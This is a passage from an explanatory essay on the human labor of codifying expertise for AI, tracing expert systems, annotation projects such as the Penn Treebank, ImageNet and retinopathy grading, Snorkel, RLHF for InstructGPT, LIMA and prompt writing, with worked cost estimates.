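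As evidence of what the money spent on Cyc had produced, Lenat pointed to paying customers, including the Cleveland Clinic and the consulting firm Accenture. For Accenture, Cyc chatted with visitors to a festival in Austin, suggested things to do from about 700 options, and showed its reasons. Lenat also said that knowledge carried over between projects. For example, the rule that pressure builds up behind a pinch in a tube was needed for a medical application but could also be used for oil wells. Even so, a new customer usually needed 6 to 18 months of customization.

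Critics have judged Cyc mainly against its original aim. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos has called it a failure because it needed an endless supply of rules and could not learn them itself. At the museum's meeting, the historian Thomas Haigh recalled hearing about Cyc as a student, as a test of whether a large enough knowledge base could start reading newspapers and teach itself the rest. After 34 years, Lenat said that Cyc was less than five years from doing so. Most of his staff had stopped writing rules and were helping Cyc to understand text. He also admitted that the project had not taught him much more about intelligence. Feigenbaum saw the switched-off reasoner as support for his emphasis on specialized knowledge, and suggested that Cyc might need 11,000 small reasoning programs instead of 1,100.

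Lenat was probably right about what expert systems lacked, but nobody could tell how many rules his method would need, a weakness that the cost per rule does not reflect. Common sense has no equivalent of the parts list that lets the builders of a computer-configuration program at least see what is missing.

### Encoding a chemistry textbook

Project Halo had a narrower scope. In the early 2000s, Vulcan, the investment company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid three teams, including one from Cycorp, to encode about 70 pages of Advanced Placement chemistry, a high-school subject taught at roughly the level of a first university course. Each team wrote the chemistry in its own formal language. Its system then had to answer exam questions the team had not seen and explain the answers in readable English. All three systems did about as well as a typical human candidate.

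The commonly quoted cost is about $10,000 per page, or $700,000 for 70 pages. At $100 an hour, one page would take 100 hours.

Chemists had already written this knowledge down and teachers had organized it for beginners, so the teams hardly needed to elicit it from experts. They still had to turn text that a student can follow into a form that a program can reason with. A textbook leaves out whatever its readers can supply, such as how to recognize which law a question calls for. Later stages of the project tried to lower the cost by giving scientists tools to enter the knowledge themselves.

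### Correcting the system one case at a time

TEIRESIAS had let doctors correct a program's mistakes instead of listing what they knew. *Interaction with Expert*, a University of Texas at Austin teaching page, gives the example of a program that ranked lung cancer first for a 17-year-old with a persistent fever and symptoms affecting the heart. The correct diagnosis was endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. A physician said that lung cancer fit the symptoms but that nobody would expect it in a patient so young. The developers then added rules to exclude certain cancers in young people. An interviewer asking about lung cancer might have taken a long time to learn of this exception.

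Ripple-down rules is a method for building a rule system entirely through corrections. Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney developed it after maintaining a program that interpreted thyroid tests. The system goes into use with few rules or none. An expert reviews its conclusions on real cases and adds a rule only when a conclusion is wrong. The software stores the new rule as an exception to the rule that produced the error, and keeps the case that prompted it.

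For an insurance adjuster, three corrections might produce the following:

1. If the policy is less than 30 days old, send the claim to the fraud team.
2. Exception to rule 1: if the customer has just moved from an older policy with the same insurer, handle the claim normally.
3. Exception to rule 2: if the customer tripled the coverage when moving, send the claim to the fraud team.

The adjuster wrote the second rule after seeing the system flag a loyal customer. The software displayed the customer's claim beside the one that had led to the first rule, and the adjuster picked out a difference that mattered. The second rule applies only where the first one has already fired, so it cannot change conclusions elsewhere in the system. The software can also immediately check whether the new exception would change the answer for a stored case.

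This removes several kinds of work that earlier builders had to do. The expert does not need a separate interview, because they are already reading the case, and they only have to justify one conclusion against one alternative. Unlike the doctors who tried TEIRESIAS, the expert does not have to understand how the program stores its rules, because the software places each one.

Pathology laboratories became the main commercial users. They use the software to add comments to blood-test reports that help doctors interpret the numbers. According to published accounts, adding a rule takes a minute or two. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) examined several years of activity logs from Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that sells the software. Experts went on adding rules for years, and they could add them very quickly however large or old the rule base was, which was the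 opposite of what XCON's maintainers experienced. At two minutes each, XCON's 3,100 yearly changes would have taken only about 100 hours.

A saving that large would be unlikely at DEC, though. Pathology suits the method because the cases arrive as tables of numbers, a specialist would review many of the reports anyway, and the comment on one report does not affect the next. In a computer cabinet, moving one component can displace several others, so a correction is harder to confine. The method also depends on someone noticing the error. If the adjuster never learns that a claim was fraudulent, no one will add a rule for it.

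Because exceptions stay in their own part of the structure, experts sometimes have to enter the same knowledge more than once. The logs also show that the work never quite ended. Ripple-down rules reduced S to very little and spread the remaining work over the years of use, in pieces so small that a laboratory might not think of them as a cost.

### Why the expert-system business shrank

In 1985, forecasters expected AI sales to grow about sixfold in five years, from $719 million to more than $4.2 billion, according to a projection reproduced in Gaines's *Knowledge Science and Technology*. They expected expert-system sales to grow even faster, from $74 million to $810 million. When Gaines looked back in 2000, those sales had apparently never materialized. Teknowledge, Hayes-Roth's old company, had about 50 employees and revenue of $12 million. A published list had included more than 60 expert-system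 shells, but most of the companies that made them had disappeared.

Phillips interviewed more than twenty people connected with the industry for *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999) to find out what had gone wrong. She mainly blames inexperienced managers from universities, confusion over whether to sell products or consulting, poor understanding of customers, and failure to control expectations. AI software often did not work with the computers and databases customers already had. Many vendors relied on expensive machines built for Lisp, the programming language AI researchers preferred, while ordinary computers were quickly becoming cheaper and better.

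The labor of acquiring knowledge helps to explain two of the problems Phillips describes, though she does not give it its own heading. She says vendors sold tools that customers did not have the expertise to use. A customer who bought a shell still had to find a knowledge engineer and free up an expert. Vendors could do that work for the customer, but then they were selling hours of labor. Every new customer's rules required more interviews, so a company that did this could not grow the way its investors expected.

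Syntelligence, a company founded in the early 1980s, avoided part of this problem. Peter Hart, one of its founders, told the Computer History Museum meeting that the company sold banks and insurers finished systems for judging the risks of commercial loans and policies. A first license cost between $1 million and $3 million. Syntelligence taught its customers to maintain the rules themselves, because the knowledge was always changing. It was profitable by the late 1980s, with thousands of users, though building the system had taken many years longer than its founders expected.

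Hype and hardware explain the market's sudden fall better than the cost of writing rules does. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in *Communications of the ACM*, attributes the collapse to a bubble of hype. Researchers had seen the danger early. In a 1984 panel discussion published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale described deep unease among colleagues who had been in the field for more than a few years. In the forecast that Gaines reproduces, specialized AI computers made up 37 percent of the expected market for 1990, nearly twice the share of expert systems. Cheaper general-purpose machines could wipe out those sales regardless of what it cost to write rules.

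Companies also kept writing rules after the boom. Gaines describes how the technology moved into ordinary business software as "business rules," which managers could edit in familiar terms with little help from programmers. Neuron Data, once a leading seller of expert system shells, became Blaze Software and supplied tools for this. Rule writing did not decline along with the vendors, which suggests that the labor of codification was not the main reason for the collapse. The cost of codifying knowledge probably kept expert systems to narrow subjects and made them hard to sell, which limited the business to a modest size, while hype and obsolete hardware led to the crash.

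Some of the surviving systems were well worth the effort. At a fermentation plant owned by the drug company Eli Lilly, an expert system took over part of the job of an employee named Phil and freed 40 hours of his time each month. Colleagues called it "Phil in a box." It paged Phil or an assistant whenever it detected a problem or its result was uncertain. In 1993 Phil and many of the plant's other experienced fermentation staff accepted early retirement, and the company lost many of the people best able to correct the system's rules.

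## Labeled examples in place of rules, 1990 to 2019

From about 1990, many builders of AI systems switched from asking experts for rules to asking them to judge individual cases. An insurance adjuster who cannot say why a letter "reads wrong" can usually still sort 500 old letters into suspicious and ordinary ones. A learning program then searches for what distinguishes the two groups. This sorting is a form of annotation, the practice of attaching human judgments, such as labels or rankings, to the examples a model learns from.

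Annotators don't have to put a skill into words, because they record only its result. In Polanyi's example of recognizing a familiar face, an annotator labels a photograph with the person's name, and the program has to learn how to recognize the face.

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, describe how this works in a program that detects eye disease in photographs. The program is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers that start at random values. The network produces a grade for each photograph, and the training software compares it with the doctors' grade and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The software repeats this many times over the whole collection, without anyone specifying what a leaking blood vessel looks like.

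Labeling examples also takes labor. A label covers one case, whereas MYCIN's rule about *Bacteroides* applied to every patient who met its conditions. Neural networks of the 2010s often needed tens of thousands to millions of labeled examples to perform at their best, according to *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017). People also make mistakes and disagree, so many projects pay for several judgments on the same item. Someone also has to write a guide that defines each label and settles awkward cases. For example, if half the letters follow a template from the internet, the adjuster's company has to decide whether that counts as suspicious before two adjusters can label them consistently. Writing the guide requires people to codify rules, which labeling was meant to avoid.

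### Words per hour in the Penn Treebank

The Penn Treebank is a collection of American English text that linguists at the University of Pennsylvania began annotating in 1989. By late 1992 its annotators had marked the part of speech of about 4.9 million words. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Marcinkiewicz and Santorini, 1993) describes an experiment the team ran near the start to find the fastest way to tag parts of speech. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics practiced for 21 hours. Each then tagged four texts of about 2,000 words by hand and corrected four similar texts that a program had tagged.

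| | Tagging by hand | Correcting machine tags |
|---|---|---|
| Time per 1,000 words | 44 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Words per hour | about 1,360 | 3,000 |
| Disagreement between annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Errors against a benchmark | 5.4% | 4.0% |

These annotators made fewer errors when they corrected a machine's draft than when they worked from scratch, even though a person correcting a draft can miss the machine's mistakes. At the speeds in the experiment, 4.9 million words would take about 3,600 hours by hand and 1,600 hours with machine tags. Output after the experiment was a little lower once idle time was included. *First Steps Towards an Annotated Database of American English* (Marcus, Santorini and Magerman, 1990) reports 3,365 words an hour over the next 408,000 words, or 2,794 with idle time. An estimate of hours that left out idle time would therefore have been about a sixth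 too low.

Marking the structure of sentences was much slower. Annotators who corrected the full output of a parser, a program that analyzes grammar, managed about 375 words an hour after three weeks and 475 after six. Simplifying the representation added 100 to 200 words an hour. The team also stopped requiring annotators to separate a verb's arguments from its adjuncts in unclear cases, which added another 150 to 200. ("On the shelf" is an argument in "put the book on the shelf," because "put" needs it, while "on the train" is an adjunct in "read the book on the train.") Dropping this requirement lost little, because even linguists could not make the distinction consistently. With both changes and a few months' practice, annotators reached 750 to over 1,000 words an hour.

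The labeling guide had to cover 36 parts of speech and 12 other tags for punctuation and symbols. One scientific text in the experiment contained a placeholder wherever the original had a formula. The guide did not mention the placeholder, so each annotator decided what part of speech it was. Excluding that text lowers disagreement in the correcting task from 4.1 to 3.5 percent. One sentence in the guide would have prevented the problem, but nobody knew it was missing until the annotators had done the work.

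### Crowds and everyday images

People without training in linguistics can label ordinary photographs. ImageNet, a project that began at Princeton University in 2007, set out to collect photographs for most of the nouns in English. Its team took the categories from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, and downloaded candidate pictures from search engines. People had to check the pictures because most were wrong. Among those for mammals, only 26 percent showed the right animal.

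Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, estimated the labor of checking pictures for 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidates each. Three people would check every picture, and each person could check two pictures a second. That comes to 600 million seconds, or 19 years without a break, and Li concluded that no graduate student would want the job. At 2,000 hours a year, the total of about 167,000 hours is 83 working years.

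In 2008 the team turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) counts 49,000 workers from 167 countries. With so many workers, the labeling took much less calendar time, but each picture still took as much human attention.

The finished collection has 14,197,122 images, according to *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016). If about a quarter of all candidates passed, as with the mammals, people checked some 55 million pictures. At three checks per picture and Li's assumed speed of half a second per check, that would have taken about 23,000 hours. This is probably a low estimate, since half a second leaves no time for reading instructions.

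Workers needed definitions even for a task this simple. In WordNet, for example, one meaning of "keyboard" is a holder with hooks for keys. Some workers did not read the definitions, so the team added a quiz on them. Harder categories also needed more votes. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), at least 10 people voted on each picture in a sample from each category, and the software used their votes to calculate how much agreement the category's other pictures needed. Confirming that a picture showed a Burmese cat might take five people, but confirming that it showed a cat would take far fewer. In a later check, 99.7 percent of the accepted images were correct.

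The labels were widely useful. In an annual contest based on ImageNet, the winning program's error rate fell from 28 percent in 2010 to 3 percent in 2016. A program made an error when the right category was not among its five guesses.

The cost rises quickly when a label has to contain more detail. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, had crowd workers outline individual objects in 328,000 photographs, which took over 70,000 hours. Workers first marked which kinds of object were present, then located each one, then traced its outline. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) converts the times to seconds per object:

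| Stage | Seconds per object |
|---|---|
| Identifying the categories present | 28.8 |
| Locating each object | 14.4 |
| Tracing the outline | 79.2 |
| Total | 122.4 |

Drawing a box around the object instead of tracing it would take about 7 seconds, reducing the total to 50.2 seconds per object. For 2.5 million objects, this would save about 50,000 hours.

Eight workers looked at every photograph in the first two stages, but only one traced each outline because tracing was slow. Other workers then judged the outline. Only about one worker in three passed the training task for outlines, so the project also took time from many people who never contributed an outline.

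Lin and colleagues compared the crowd with seven experts, all co-authors. Eight crowd workers together found more of the object categories in a picture than any single expert did. This result depends on the categories, which a four-year-old could easily recognize, because a crowd can replace an expert only when it already has the relevant tacit knowledge. Telling a violin from a viola may require specialized knowledge, and projects with such categories had to train and test their workers first.

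### Eye doctors as annotators

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from diabetes that can cause blindness. Doctors screen for it by looking at photographs of the back of the eye. To train their network, Gulshan and colleagues paid 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees to grade 128,175 photographs between May and December 2015. Each photograph received three to seven grades. Graders supplied an average of 9,774 grades each, or about 528,000 in total, which is just over four per photograph. The work was divided very unevenly, with one person grading 62,508 photographs and another only 20.

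On a separate set of nearly 10,000 photographs, the 2016 network detected 90.3 percent of the cases that needed a referral and cleared 98.1 percent of the others. At a more cautious setting, it detected 97.5 percent and cleared 93.4 percent. The team judged it against the majority opinion of eight ophthalmologists.

The team started the network with the weights of one that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, which improved its performance. Some of the labor behind the medical system therefore came from people paid to label those photographs, and a count of the doctors' hours leaves out their work.

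The team also tested how many grades it had needed. Performance leveled off at around 60,000 photographs. Extra grades for each training photograph made no clear difference, but for the photographs used to measure and adjust the network, using one grade instead of an average of 4.5 reduced performance by 36 percent. If both findings held together, one grade each for 60,000 training photographs and 4.5 each for the roughly 24,000 others might have been enough, for a total of about 170,000 grades, a third of what the doctors supplied. The team did not test this combination and could hardly have known the right numbers before collecting the grades.

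### The unit cost of a labeled collection

For a system that learns from labels, most of the set-up effort S can be broken down as follows:

**S = (h × k × m) + G + T + D**

Here h is hours per label, k is the number of labels per item, and m is the number of items. G is the time spent writing guidelines, T is the time spent training annotators, and D is the time spent settling disagreements. These terms do not include programming time.

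The example below compares two collections, one of everyday objects and one of retinas, each with about 128,000 images and 528,000 labels. Crowd workers take 10 seconds per label, the average Ratner and colleagues report for a simple task on Mechanical Turk. Physicians take a minute, the rate *Deep learning in estimating prevalence and systemic risk factors for diabetic retinopathy* uses to count 1,554.8 human hours for 93,293 images. The wages of $10 an hour for crowd workers and $150 for physicians are assumptions, as are the hours for guidelines, training and disagreements. A specialist at $150 an hour writes the guidelines for both collections.

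| | Crowd | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling | 1,467 hours | 8,800 hours |
| Guidelines | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Training | 150 hours (300 people) | 108 hours (54 people) |
| Settling disagreements | none (majority vote) | 640 hours (5% of images) |
| Total time | 1,657 hours | 9,588 hours |
| Total cost | about $22,000 | about $1.44 million |

Excluding the other items, the physicians' labels cost 90 times as much as the crowd's, because each label takes six times as long and each hour costs 15 times as much. The guide accounts for more than a quarter of the crowd project's cost but less than half a percent of the physicians'. Physicians bring years of training that the project does not pay for, so they depend less on the guide than crowd workers do.

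The time per label is the least reliable number in the physicians' column. *Integrated image-based deep learning and language models for primary diabetes care* (2024) found that primary care physicians took a median of 14.66 seconds per eye to decide whether to refer a patient to a specialist. At that speed, 528,000 labels would take about 2,150 hours and cost roughly $320,000. Gulshan's graders had more to do, since they also judged disease severity and image quality.

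An expert who labels examples is doing the ordinary job in advance, so the time spent labeling can be compared with the time the system later saves. At a minute per image, doctors could read about 575,000 photographs in 9,588 hours. The system starts to save human time only after it has read that many, and later still if doctors keep checking its results.

### Disagreement between experts

Gulshan's team chose eight ophthalmologists with consistent grading records to grade its main test set. Even so, all eight agreed on only 19.6 percent of the photographs that the majority considered serious enough to refer. A single dissenter is enough to prevent unanimity, and on average 77.7 percent of the doctors agreed about such a photograph. They were unanimous much more often about photographs that did not need a referral, agreeing fully on 85.6 percent of them.

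Some of the disagreement is noise, caused by a tired grader or a slip of the mouse. But the doctors were all using the same written scale of severity, so the disagreement also shows where the scale left them to rely on personal judgment. Across all the photographs, two doctors gave the same answer 95.9 percent of the time, and a doctor who saw the same photograph twice repeated the first answer 95.8 percent of the time. These similar rates suggest that much of the disagreement came from borderline photographs rather than from doctors following different schools of thought, though most of the photographs behind both figures showed healthy eyes.

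Having several people label the same examples reveals such gaps early. If several geologists had labeled the same readings for the Dipmeter Advisor, Schlumberger would have seen from the first batch that its expert's style was unusual.

The right response to disagreement among annotators depends on its cause. Collecting more votes helps when annotators are careless, and adding a rule to the guide helps when the guide has left something out, as it did with the Treebank's formulas. Neither helps when the case is ambiguous. One Treebank sentence mentions "a boatload of samurai warriors blown ashore 375 years ago," where "blown ashore" can describe either the boatload or the warriors with no real difference in meaning. The Treebank team let annotators record both readings so they would not have to choose arbitrarily.

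A majority vote is cheaper but discards this information, along with the opinion of a doctor who notices something the others miss. Gulshan and colleagues warn that their network may do less well on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would overlook. In Collins's terms, the vote approximates a collective standard as one group applied it in one year. The same problem affects preference comparisons, in which people choose the better of two AI answers.

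### Snorkel and the return of rules

By the 2010s, labeling had itself become a bottleneck. Ratner and colleagues also found that goals tended to change during a project. If a company decides to separate exaggerated claims from invented ones, someone may have to relabel all the old letters.

The Snorkel system lets experts write rough rules that label data, an approach known as data programming. Each rule, or labeling function, either labels an item or abstains. Suppose the task is to find sentences in medical papers which report that a chemical causes a disease. One function checks whether the word "causes" appears between the two names. If it does, the function labels the sentence yes when the chemical comes first and no when the disease comes first. If the word is missing, it abstains.

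Such rules are often wrong and often conflict. Snorkel applies all of them to a large unlabeled collection and records their votes in a table, with a row for each item and a column for each function. A statistical model then estimates each function's accuracy from how the functions agree and disagree, without using any correct answers. Roughly speaking, a function gets more weight if it usually agrees with several independent ones and less if it keeps contradicting them. The model combines the weighted votes into a probability for each item, such as a 0.8 chance that a sentence reports a cause.

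Finally, a neural network learns from these probabilities and can pick up clues that none of the functions check for, such as other phrasings of "causes." To extract chemical reactions from scientific abstracts, experts wrote 16 functions for about 65,000 candidate pairs. Results were measured by F1, a 0-to-100 score that balances missed cases against false alarms. The functions' combined votes scored 33.8, and the network trained on them scored 54.1.

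These rules are much more forgiving than an expert system's. XCON's maintainers had to worry about how each new rule would interact with thousands of others, but Snorkel uses contradictions between labeling functions as evidence about which ones to trust. It also estimates the number that MYCIN's experts had to attach to each hunch themselves. When the definition of a label changes, the expert can edit a few functions and run them again.

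Ratner and colleagues tested the method at a workshop for biomedical researchers, all of whom could program. Fourteen participants had 2.5 hours to write functions for finding pairs of spouses in news articles. Networks trained using their functions scored 30.4 on average, compared with 20.9 for networks trained on seven hours of hand labeling (about 2,500 labels at 10 seconds each). Individual participants' scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, and eight of the 14 matched or beat the hand-labeled networks.

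The paper's figure of 2.8 times faster model building is seven hours of hand labeling divided by 2.5 hours of writing functions. It leaves out the instruction, which together with the writing took a seven-hour day. A first-time user therefore got better results but saved no time, and would start saving time only with the second project. The hand labels also came from crowd workers. At $50 an hour for a researcher and $10 for a crowd worker, writing the functions would cost $125 and the labels $70.

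Writing functions to label examples is more worthwhile when only an expert can supply the labels. In another project, radiologists helped write 18 functions that searched the text of 3,851 X-ray reports for signs of an abnormality. The resulting labels trained a network to read the X-rays themselves. It scored 72.0 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with 76.2 for a network trained on hand labels. The functions dealt only with the wording of reports, so the radiologists never had to explain what an abnormal lung looks like.

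## Pretrained models, human feedback and prompts, 2020 to 2024

A team that has labeled 128,000 retina photographs has to start almost from nothing if it next wants a model that sorts insurance letters. Foundation models removed much of this repeated work by training first on a huge body of general text, a stage called pretraining.

### Learning from text that people had already written

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage. Training works much as it did for the network that learned from eye doctors' grades, except that the label is the token the author wrote next, so nobody has to add it.

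To predict text well, a model needs knowledge of the world as well as grammar. It can sensibly continue "The policy began three days before the fire, so the adjuster" only if it has learned that claims on new policies make insurers suspicious, and it learns this from texts that nobody wrote to instruct a machine. Cyc's staff had to work out by introspection what writers leave unsaid, one rule at a time. Pretraining captures some of the same knowledge indirectly, because writers who never mention that big things do not fit inside small ones still produce thousands of sentences consistent with that fact.

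OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, could do many tasks with very little further instruction. A user could describe the task in a prompt, which is the text the model continues, or include a few worked examples. An insurer sorting letters could paste in two suspicious letters and two ordinary ones, each labeled, followed by a new letter. The model would continue the pattern and label the new letter without further training.

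Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, used a smaller pretrained model to measure how many labels a prompt saves. They trained the model for each task in two ways. One version received only texts and labels, and had to work out the task from the labels. The other also received a short prompt written by a person, such as "Based on the previous passage," followed by a question and a blank for the answer. They compared how many labeled examples each version needed to reach the same accuracy.

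| Task | Labels the prompt was worth |
|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (large collection) | about 3,500 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | about 750 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (small collection) | about 280 |
| Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | about −420 |

At 10 seconds per label, 3,500 labels take nearly 10 hours, and at a physician's rate of a minute each they take 58 hours. Writing the prompt takes a few minutes. The last row shows that a prompt can also make results worse, and both versions still needed some labels. Even so, this was strong early evidence that codifying expertise had become less work. The saving also recurs with each new task, so an insurer with twenty sorting tasks avoids most of the work of twenty labeling projects.

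### The hours behind the training text

Pretraining uses text that people had already written for other reasons, mostly without payment from AI companies. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write this text. They assumed a person writes 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model, and for GPT-4 it would have cost 300 times as much.

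At those rates, writing a trillion words would take about 556 million hours and cost $2.1 billion. Kandpal and Raffel value the text used by many recent models at over $10 billion. At the same rates, $10 billion would pay for 2.6 billion hours of writing, or 1.3 million working years.

Both assumptions are deliberately low. Thirty words a minute is a slow typing speed, but it leaves no time for thinking, research or editing. The method gives a cost of $85,560 for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whose 15th edition actually cost $32 million before printing. The wage is a legal minimum, and at $30 an hour the total would be nearly eight times higher.

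Other features of the estimate push it up. Kandpal and Raffel aim to price an equally useful collection, but they count every word equally, including spam and repeated pages. A developer who had to pay by the word would surely commission far less text, and Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which small, carefully filtered collections trained good models. The ratio of the estimate to training costs also rises whenever computing gets cheaper, even if the text stays the same. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has a ratio of 6,000, well above the range of 10 to 1,000 given in the paper's abstract.

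The estimate is therefore more useful as an indication of scale than as an amount to charge to AI systems. It should not be included in S, the set-up effort for a particular system, because someone who explained a claims procedure on a forum did it to help another person and would have done so anyway, and because the same text can train any number of models. But the existing text does explain how S could fall so far, since a model can learn from what people wrote down. The model still lacks the exceptions that only an insurer's own staff remember.

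Kandpal and Raffel argue that the people who wrote the training text deserve payment. They also present the opposing view that a software engineer who learns something from a blog post and earns a promotion owes the blogger nothing. By the end of 2024, part of this labor already had a price, because some publishers and the discussion site Reddit had sold licenses to AI companies.

### Demonstrations, rankings and a learned reward

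A pretrained model continues text, which is not always what its user wants. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it produced more story assignments. OpenAI tried to fix this with human feedback in InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps.

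First, the contractors wrote demonstrations, which are good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the model produced four to nine answers to each of many prompts, and a contractor ranked each set from best to worst. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, which makes efficient use of the contractor's reading time.

The team used these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The scores are meant to predict which of two answers a contractor would choose:

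**Probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent, and if A scores one point higher, it is 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

In the third step, the main model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training software adjusted the main model so that its answers would score higher. A penalty kept the main model from drifting too far from the version trained on demonstrations. This step needed no new human judgments.

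| Data | What contractors did | Prompts for training | Prompts for validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Wrote an answer | 12,725 | 1,653 |
| Rankings | Ranked 4 to 9 answers | 33,207 | 17,887 |
| Practice against the reward model | Nothing | 31,144 | 16,185 |

By a rough estimate, writing the demonstrations and ranking the answers for InstructGPT took 5,000 to 9,000 hours. The demonstrations averaged 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts, or about 470,000 words altogether. At 10 words a minute, including time to think, they would take nearly 800 hours. Besides ranking the answers, contractors rated each one and answered up to eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. If each set of answers took 5 to 10 minutes, the rankings took 4,300 to 8,500 hours. The total is similar to the 10,000 hours that Gevarter gave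 as the norm for one expert system in 1982, but InstructGPT could serve customers with thousands of different tasks.

Contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. At equal size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. To make the comparison fairer, two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put in front of every GPT-3 prompt. The best text they found reduced that figure only to 71 percent.

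Collecting feedback also required a labeling guide, which changed throughout the project. The team first asked contractors whether answers were "potentially harmful," but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Contractors prioritized helpfulness when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and usually only one person judged each comparison.

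These 40 people were also mostly generalists. Ouyang and colleagues told them to skip items that required expertise they lacked. The model could learn from their rankings to answer politely and stay on topic, but it could learn little about what an experienced adjuster looks for in a letter.

### LIMA and the case for a thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that even this amount of labor was mostly unnecessary. According to their "superficial alignment hypothesis," a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training only teaches it which style to use with people. To make their model, also called LIMA, they trained a pretrained model from Meta on just 1,000 prompts and answers, with no rankings. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of leading products on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better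 in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 percent of those with an OpenAI model trained on human feedback.

Comparing the number of examples overstates the difference between LIMA and InstructGPT. LIMA's answers were long, totaling about 685,000 tokens, slightly more than all of InstructGPT's demonstrations. Counting examples can mislead in the same way as counting rules in an expert system. LIMA did avoid the labor of ranking, which was probably the larger part of the work.

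Volunteers had already done most of the writing. The researchers took 750 of the examples from online communities, including 400 from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. From Stack Exchange they kept only answers that readers' votes had given a score of at least 10, which amounts to free annotation. On Reddit, where jokes often collect the most votes, they had to choose by hand. They wrote another 200 answers themselves, about 50,000 words, and described this work as "laborious." They took the last 50 from an existing collection and edited them lightly.

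Whether 1,000 examples are enough depends on what the model has to learn. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of a model on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. On a mathematics test, the LIMA copy got 14.7 percent right and the other got 46.5 percent. In further tests, formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving as the researchers added thousands more. They did this work at Scale AI, which sells human-labeled data and so benefits if models need more of it, but their tests had objective answers, so the result is hard to attribute to bias. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise concludes that much of what later training adds is style, but that improvements in reasoning may be more than stylistic.

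In the same experiment, GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, compared the two copies' answers to the mathematics questions. It chose the LIMA copy 84.4 percent of the time, although most of that copy's answers were wrong. An organization that relied on such comparisons could easily and wrongly conclude that it needed no experts.

### Writing prompts

Writing a prompt also codifies expertise, but a prompt is usually much shorter than a rule base because pretraining already covers basics such as what an insurance policy is. The writer only has to add what is specific to the job, but this still takes skill and time. *PromptSource* (2022) reports that by January 2022 a public project had collected 2,052 English prompts for 170 language datasets from almost 50 contributors.

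More detailed prompts do not always improve results. *PlotPick* (2026), which tests how well models read numbers off charts, found no measurable gain from a detailed prompt over a two-sentence one. An earlier version reported a gain of 1 to 3 points because of a scoring mistake. The comparison used only one run per prompt. The standard for reading a chart correctly is also the same everywhere, and extra instructions probably matter more when the standard varies between organizations, such as how much suspicion an insurer will tolerate.

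Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, found that people without AI training drew broad conclusions from single failures when designing prompts. They abandoned prompts that might have worked well overall, even though their software let them test prompts systematically. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, cite similar behavior among developers and machine-learning academics, so technical knowledge is only part of the remedy.

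Suppose an adjuster writes a prompt for flagging suspicious letters and tries it on one letter, which the model wrongly flags because the customer used a template. The adjuster adds "ignore templates," retests the letter and is satisfied. The new instruction may let through a dozen fraudulent letters copied from the same website, but the adjuster would have to rerun the prompt on many old letters to find out. XCON's maintainers also had trouble predicting how a new rule would affect the rest of the system. A prompt is easier to edit than XCON's rules, so people may be more tempted to skip the test.

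*Reframing Conversational Design in HRI* (2026), a paper on conversations between people and robots, still describes users who do not know where to begin and then proceed by trial and error.

### Criteria drift

Testing a prompt on many cases requires a standard for judging the results. Shankar and colleagues watched nine professionals who build software with language models try to set such a standard. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and leave out hashtags. Participants used a tool called EvalGen to choose criteria, grade some outputs as good or bad, and turn the criteria into automatic checks.

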